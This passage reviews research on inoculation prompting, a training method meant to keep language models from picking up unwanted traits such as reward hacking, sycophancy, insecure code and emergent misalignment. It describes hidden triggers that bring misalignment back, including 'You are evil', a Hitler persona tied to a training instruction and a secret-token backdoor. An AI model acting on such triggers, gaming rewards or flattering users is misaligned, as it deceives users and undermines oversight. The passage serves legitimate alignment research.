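Spanish and capitals always occurred together in the training examples, so the instruction evidently separated the two features. However, the 75% fell to 35% when the test prompt did not include anything about being concise. Asking for Spanish also made GPT-4.1 worse at learning the capitals.

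The method also works when the traits occur in different examples. GPT-4.1 trained on an even mixture of Spanish and French answers used Spanish about 60% of the time. When the researchers added a request for Spanish to the Spanish half only, the model reliably answered in French.

To reduce emergent misalignment, Tan and colleagues included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in the training prompt. This greatly reduced broad misconduct in models trained on insecure code, answers that exploit a flawed scoring rule, or unpopular tastes in art and music. The models still showed the narrow behaviour in their training data, such as writing insecure code, perhaps because the instruction described malice in general.

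In the other paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used smaller models and also measured whether the models still learned the useful part of the data.

| Training data | Model | Unwanted trait | Wanted skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code written to pass only the test shown | Qwen2-7B | Fewer solutions that work only on that test | More correct solutions |
| Restaurant reviews in which a mention of ambiance always goes with a good rating | Llama 3 8B | Less reliance on ambiance | Most of the lost accuracy recovered with the best instruction |
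| Maths answers that praise the user and agree with a correct solution | Gemma 2B | Less agreement with wrong solutions, with most instructions that call the user correct | Slightly lower accuracy |
| Persuasive but hostile replies from Reddit | Qwen2-7B | Less harassment with four of five instructions | Slightly more persuasive |

In the restaurant reviews, ambiance is a misleading cue like the driver's brake light, and the researchers reversed the pattern for the test. When the training prompt describes the pattern, training apparently does less to teach the model the shortcut.

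The training answers in the maths experiment open with praise such as "Excellent work!", which is similar to "Great question!" When the training prompt asked for praise, the student praised users less after training, but most of these prompts did not reduce its tendency to agree with wrong solutions. The student had learned both behaviours from the same answers, but reducing each one took a separate instruction.

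### Why a request protects against the trait

Both groups think the method works because the request already brings out the trait, so training has less to change. Wichers and colleagues tested this by measuring how strongly each candidate instruction brought out the unwanted trait before training, and how well it protected the model when used in training. The two measures had correlations of 0.57 for coding with a Mixtral model, 0.57 for agreeing with wrong solutions, 0.69 for hostile replies and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews.

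This is decent evidence, but the correlations are probably higher because they include neutral and unrelated instructions, which neither bring out the trait nor protect against it. There were also exceptions. A worked example of cheating code brought out no cheating in Mixtral but protected well against it, and three instructions strongly brought out agreement in Gemma but gave little protection.

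An experiment by Tan and colleagues comes closer to isolating the cause. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German when told "You are Alice" and in Spanish when told "You are Bob." They then trained it on German answers with the Alice instruction, and it still answered in Spanish as Bob. When they skipped the first stage, the same training made it answer in German as Bob too. The Alice instruction kept German from spreading only if the model had already learned to associate the two. The instruction was less effective in a similar experiment with capital letters.

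A member of Wichers and colleagues' project said in a comment on *Inoculation prompting*, a post about the work, that the team had first expected the request for bad answers to work by making those answers count as obedience. The commenter now thinks it works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training does not strengthen the bad behaviour.

Evidence from number lists also favours this view. Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on about 30,000 lists from a teacher told to love owls, which raised the share of answers naming the owl as its favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. Adding an instruction to love owls to the training prompt prevented the rise, and so did adding one to hate them, but an instruction to love birds didn't. An instruction to hate owls can't explain a teacher's love of them, but it does make the model more likely to produce the word. This agrees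 with Kim and Choi's finding that teachers trained to dislike an animal promoted its name as much as teachers trained to like it.

The loving instruction should work here because, if the student starts as a copy of the teacher and gets the teacher's prompt, it already gives every number the same probability that the teacher did. The student then has nothing to learn from the numbers except sampling noise and the effects of filtering.

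### When an irrelevant sentence also works

A model might show a trait less at test time just because the test prompt differs from the training prompt. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated seven of the earlier experiments with weaker models and added irrelevant sentences as controls, such as one about which way Venus spins. In most setups, at least one irrelevant sentence suppressed some trait moderately or strongly. In the experiment with Spanish and capitals, irrelevant sentences instead made the traits spread more.

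They call this *conditionalization*, meaning that the model learns to show a trait mainly when some feature of its training prompts is present. Nief and colleagues found the same thing in a student whose preference for wolves depended on the prompt it had trained with. Conditionalization also explains why inoculation often weakened the wanted trait. In one setup, the answers were playful and in French, and the training prompt asked for playfulness, but the student ended up using less French as well.

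Rewording the request thousands of times may help, because the traits then can't attach to one fixed sentence. This restored most of the French and increased playfulness only slightly, but in most other setups the unwanted trait came back too. Some instructions also called for everything the training answers did, such as giving harmful medical advice. These can suppress the unwanted trait simply by leaving the model nothing to learn.

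Riché and Warncke used only one training run per condition. They don't attribute the whole effect to changing the prompt, and other experiments support them. Tan and colleagues found that an instruction that closely resembled a successful one but didn't mention any errors in the code gave no protection. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports a larger replication on three models with 6.9 billion parameters. A strong request for the trait reduced misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and such requests protected the models better than placebo prompts did.

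### How the trait comes back

A trait that disappears under ordinary prompts may still be in the model. Tan and colleagues could easily bring out misalignment in their inoculated models by telling them "You are evil." More surprisingly, "You write insecure code" and "You write secure code" also brought out some broad misalignment. Neither prompt is an instruction to be malicious, and neither had appeared in training.

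Dubiński and colleagues found that still more innocent prompts can trigger misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction to be malicious and evil, then tested it under various system prompts. The model gave misaligned answers even when the system prompt told it to seek the truth. The same prompt did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

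In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on 90 answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format, mixed with 3,000 harmless examples. When asked for its name in that format, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of its answers. The researchers then added an instruction to the training prompt to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. Nine of ten models trained this way rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but nearly always did when given the training instruction. Some also did so when told never to adopt unexpected characters. With a different training instruction, far fewer prompts triggered the behavior, so these results are better evidence that it can happen than that it usually does.

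The toy model predicts that the original request will bring the trait back, but not that the opposite request will too. In a real model, the trait seems to depend partly on the wording and form of the instruction, and an instruction with the opposite meaning shares much of that wording.

#### Adding examples without the flaw

Children stop copying a useless step most reliably when they see someone succeed without it. A trainer can similarly include a few examples with the wanted trait but not the unwanted one. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) tested this in six setups where 95% of the distinct examples showed both traits. They repeated the other 5%, which showed only the wanted trait, until it made up a quarter of the training data, and paired it with varied ordinary prompts. The examples with both traits all came with the usual request for the unwanted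 trait.

This method left less of the unwanted trait than ordinary inoculation in every setup, and on average it kept more of the wanted trait. Models did worse when they trained on the same mixture with the request in every prompt, so repeating the clean examples explains only part of the benefit. The demonstrations had to show the model what to do when the prompt doesn't ask for the trait.

Putting flawed examples among the clean ones brought back much of the unwanted trait, but the opposite sorting mistake did little harm. Replacing up to half of the flawed answers with clean ones weakened the trait roughly in proportion to the share replaced, even when the tester repeated the training request. A model that matches the frequencies in its training data would behave this way.

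#### A request that nobody can type

Users of a finished model can still type the English request, or something like it. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) replaced that request with an invented token. They taught a frozen model what the token meant, using about a thousand pairs of answers, one with the trait and one without. They then used the token as the training request, mixed in clean examples, and deleted the token before testing.

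When Qwen3.6-27B was trained on reckless advice about extreme sports using the method of Dymkiewicz and colleagues, typing the English request produced misaligned answers 32% of the time. With the new method, the rate was 0.1%. The trait was still there, however, and an automated prompt search with access to the model's weights brought much of it back in Gemma and some of it in OLMo, though not in Qwen.

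Neither method works for every trait. The table shows how much of each unwanted trait remained when the model wasn't asked to show it. The harassment figures are scores out of 100.

| Unwanted trait | Model | No request in training | English request | Invented token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code written to pass only the given test | Qwen | 96.3% | 4.9% | 4.4% |
| | OLMo | 87.1% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer | Qwen | 29.8% | 17.7% | 27.4% |
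| | OLMo | 14.9% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| Harassment | Qwen | 24.7 | 18.2 | 20.2 |
| | OLMo | 8.8 | 20.3 | 19.7 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the cheating code, and about 55% to 65% of the models' solutions were correct. Training with either kind of request included clean examples, so the requests may not fully explain these results. Agreement with wrong answers fell only in Qwen, and mainly with the English request. OLMo's replies became more hostile with either method.

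*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* offers an explanation for the poor results on agreement. With cheating code, the model only has to stop cheating, but a model that stops agreeing with a false claim must still reject the claim and give the right answer, which inoculated models rarely did.

### Supplying the trait without words

An instruction can't bring out a trait that the model refuses to show or doesn't have. None of the instructions that Wichers and colleagues tested made the Qwen2-7B base model cheat on coding tasks before training, so they couldn't choose among the instructions by how well each one elicited cheating. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by putting the trait into a set of weights instead of a prompt.

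They first train a LoRA correction on separate data that shows only the unwanted trait. Then they freeze it, add a new correction and train that on the mixed data. If W is the original weights, A_u the frozen correction and A_t the new one, the model computes its training loss with

W + A_u + A_t

but the finished model uses only

W + A_t

The frozen correction does the job of the request. It makes the unwanted trait probable already, so A_t has less reason to learn it.

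One test used a cipher the model didn't know. The cipher shifts the first letter of each word by seven places, the second by eight and so on, which turns "oui" into "vcr". All the training answers were in French written in this cipher, and the aim was to teach the model to answer in French without the cipher. Requesting the cipher in the training prompts didn't stop the model from learning it. When a frozen correction supplied the cipher instead, the model learned to answer in ordinary French, even though none of its training answers contained an ordinary French word.

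The adapters also worked for hate speech, which a safety-trained model refuses to write on request, and partly for flattery in a base model that follows instructions poorly. Across all nine setups, the simplest version suppressed unwanted traits more strongly than prompts did but kept less of the wanted ones. Two variants with adjustable gates kept more of the wanted traits but suppressed the unwanted ones less. The averages are too uncertain to say how much better the adapters are overall.

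The adapters also left fewer accidental triggers. In three setups where inoculation prompts had created triggers, the researchers found none with the simplest adapter, whether they searched with handwritten prompts or an automated method. One of the gated variants left some. A frozen correction with random weights didn't suppress the unwanted trait, so adding an arbitrary disturbance during training isn't enough to protect the model.

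The adapters make it harder to argue that inoculation works because the model understands its situation, since a LoRA correction contains no reason for the bad answers and no permission to give them. A reason may still help in some cases, but inoculation often works just by inducing the trait during training.

#### Acting on activations and updates

Two other methods change the model's internal activations during training. *Preventative steering*, from Chen and colleagues, adds a fixed vector v that pushes the activations h towards the unwanted trait:

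h + αv

The trainer removes the vector afterwards. Like an inoculation prompt, it supplies the trait so that the weights don't have to learn it.

*Concept ablation fine-tuning*, from Casademunt and colleagues, does the reverse. It finds the directions in the activations that represent the unwanted concept and removes the activations' component along them throughout training:

h − Ph

Here P projects onto those directions, so the model can't use the concept to lower its loss. The experiment that prevented emergent misalignment by removing a shared set of directions worked the same way.

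Riché and colleagues found that preventative steering did about as well as prompts across the nine setups, and that it succeeded in two of the three where prompts couldn't bring out the trait. Concept ablation did worse on average. This ranking is tentative because the results varied a lot between setups and the researchers were testing their own method against steering and ablation.

Africa and Holmes also tested a method that directs the updates from flagged examples into separate weights and then deletes those weights. This method left less of the unwanted trait than their own did, but in Qwen and Gemma it also left less of the wanted trait. All these methods act on the student during training, whereas patching a teacher's attention heads changes the demonstrations before the student trains on them.

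### Use at Anthropic

Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic researchers tried inoculation prompting in the company's production reinforcement learning, on models that had learned *reward hacking* (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). The method reduced the resulting misalignment by 75% to 90%, and the company began using it in training Claude. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used it for Claude Opus 4.6 in high-risk training settings and for Claude Mythos Preview as a backup. They also cite a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues in which it only partly protected against reward hacking in reinforcement learning.

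The method may suit reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning. Mallen, a co-author of Wichers and colleagues, points out that general requests worked well in reinforcement learning at Anthropic, while his group's supervised experiments needed requests that described the exact misbehaviour. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answers with the request in place, so those answers are fairly probable for it. In supervised fine-tuning, the answers come from someone else and may be bad in ways that a general request doesn't bring out.

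Dubiński and colleagues tested part of this idea with supervised fine-tuning on false answers to trivia questions. When GPT-4.1 trained on its own false answers, repeating the training request later produced misaligned answers 11.6% of the time, compared with 21.6% when it trained on another model's. Including reasoning in the training data also seems to help, since DeepSeek-V3.1's rate was 3.1% after training on answers with their reasoning and 6.3% after training on the same answers without it.

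The 75% to 90% reduction comes from tests that didn't repeat the training request, so it doesn't show how the models would behave if a user wrote something similar to that request.

### Which incidental features a request can reduce

The evidence is strongest for stylistic features that take only a few words to describe. Requests in the training prompt have reduced playfulness, praise, and the use of capitals or a particular language, mostly in models trained only on examples with the feature. The main drawback is that the wanted features often weaken too.

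When the flaw is an error, the results depend on what the model has to do instead. Requesting the error in the training prompt worked well against code that passes only one test and against a misleading cue in restaurant reviews, but poorly against agreement with false claims. With insecure code, the general request for malice reduced the broad misconduct but left the security holes in the code.

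Researchers have tested this method much less on hidden traits. Tan and colleagues describe their owl experiment as preliminary, and the preference they prevented was weak to begin with. The trainer also has to know what to ask for, since a request to love birds was too vague to stop a preference for owls. But the trainer doesn't always need exact knowledge. In another of their experiments, a secret marker in the prompt made a model misbehave, and an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token" greatly weakened the marker's effect.

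None of these experiments tested ways to reduce answer length, the habit of writing "Wait" before there is anything to reconsider, or a watermark. A prompt requesting the watermark would probably fail because the model has no access to the secret key, but an adapter trained on other watermarked text might supply the watermark.

They also didn't test the kind of teacher framing that matters most for the comparison with children, a statement about the demonstrator without a request for the feature. An experimenter could add the same pointless step to a set of correct solutions and train three student models on them. One student's prompts would include a request for the step, another's would include a statement that the author adds it out of habit, and the third's wouldn't mention it. Counting how often the step appears in each student's later answers would show whether the explanation alone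 makes a difference.
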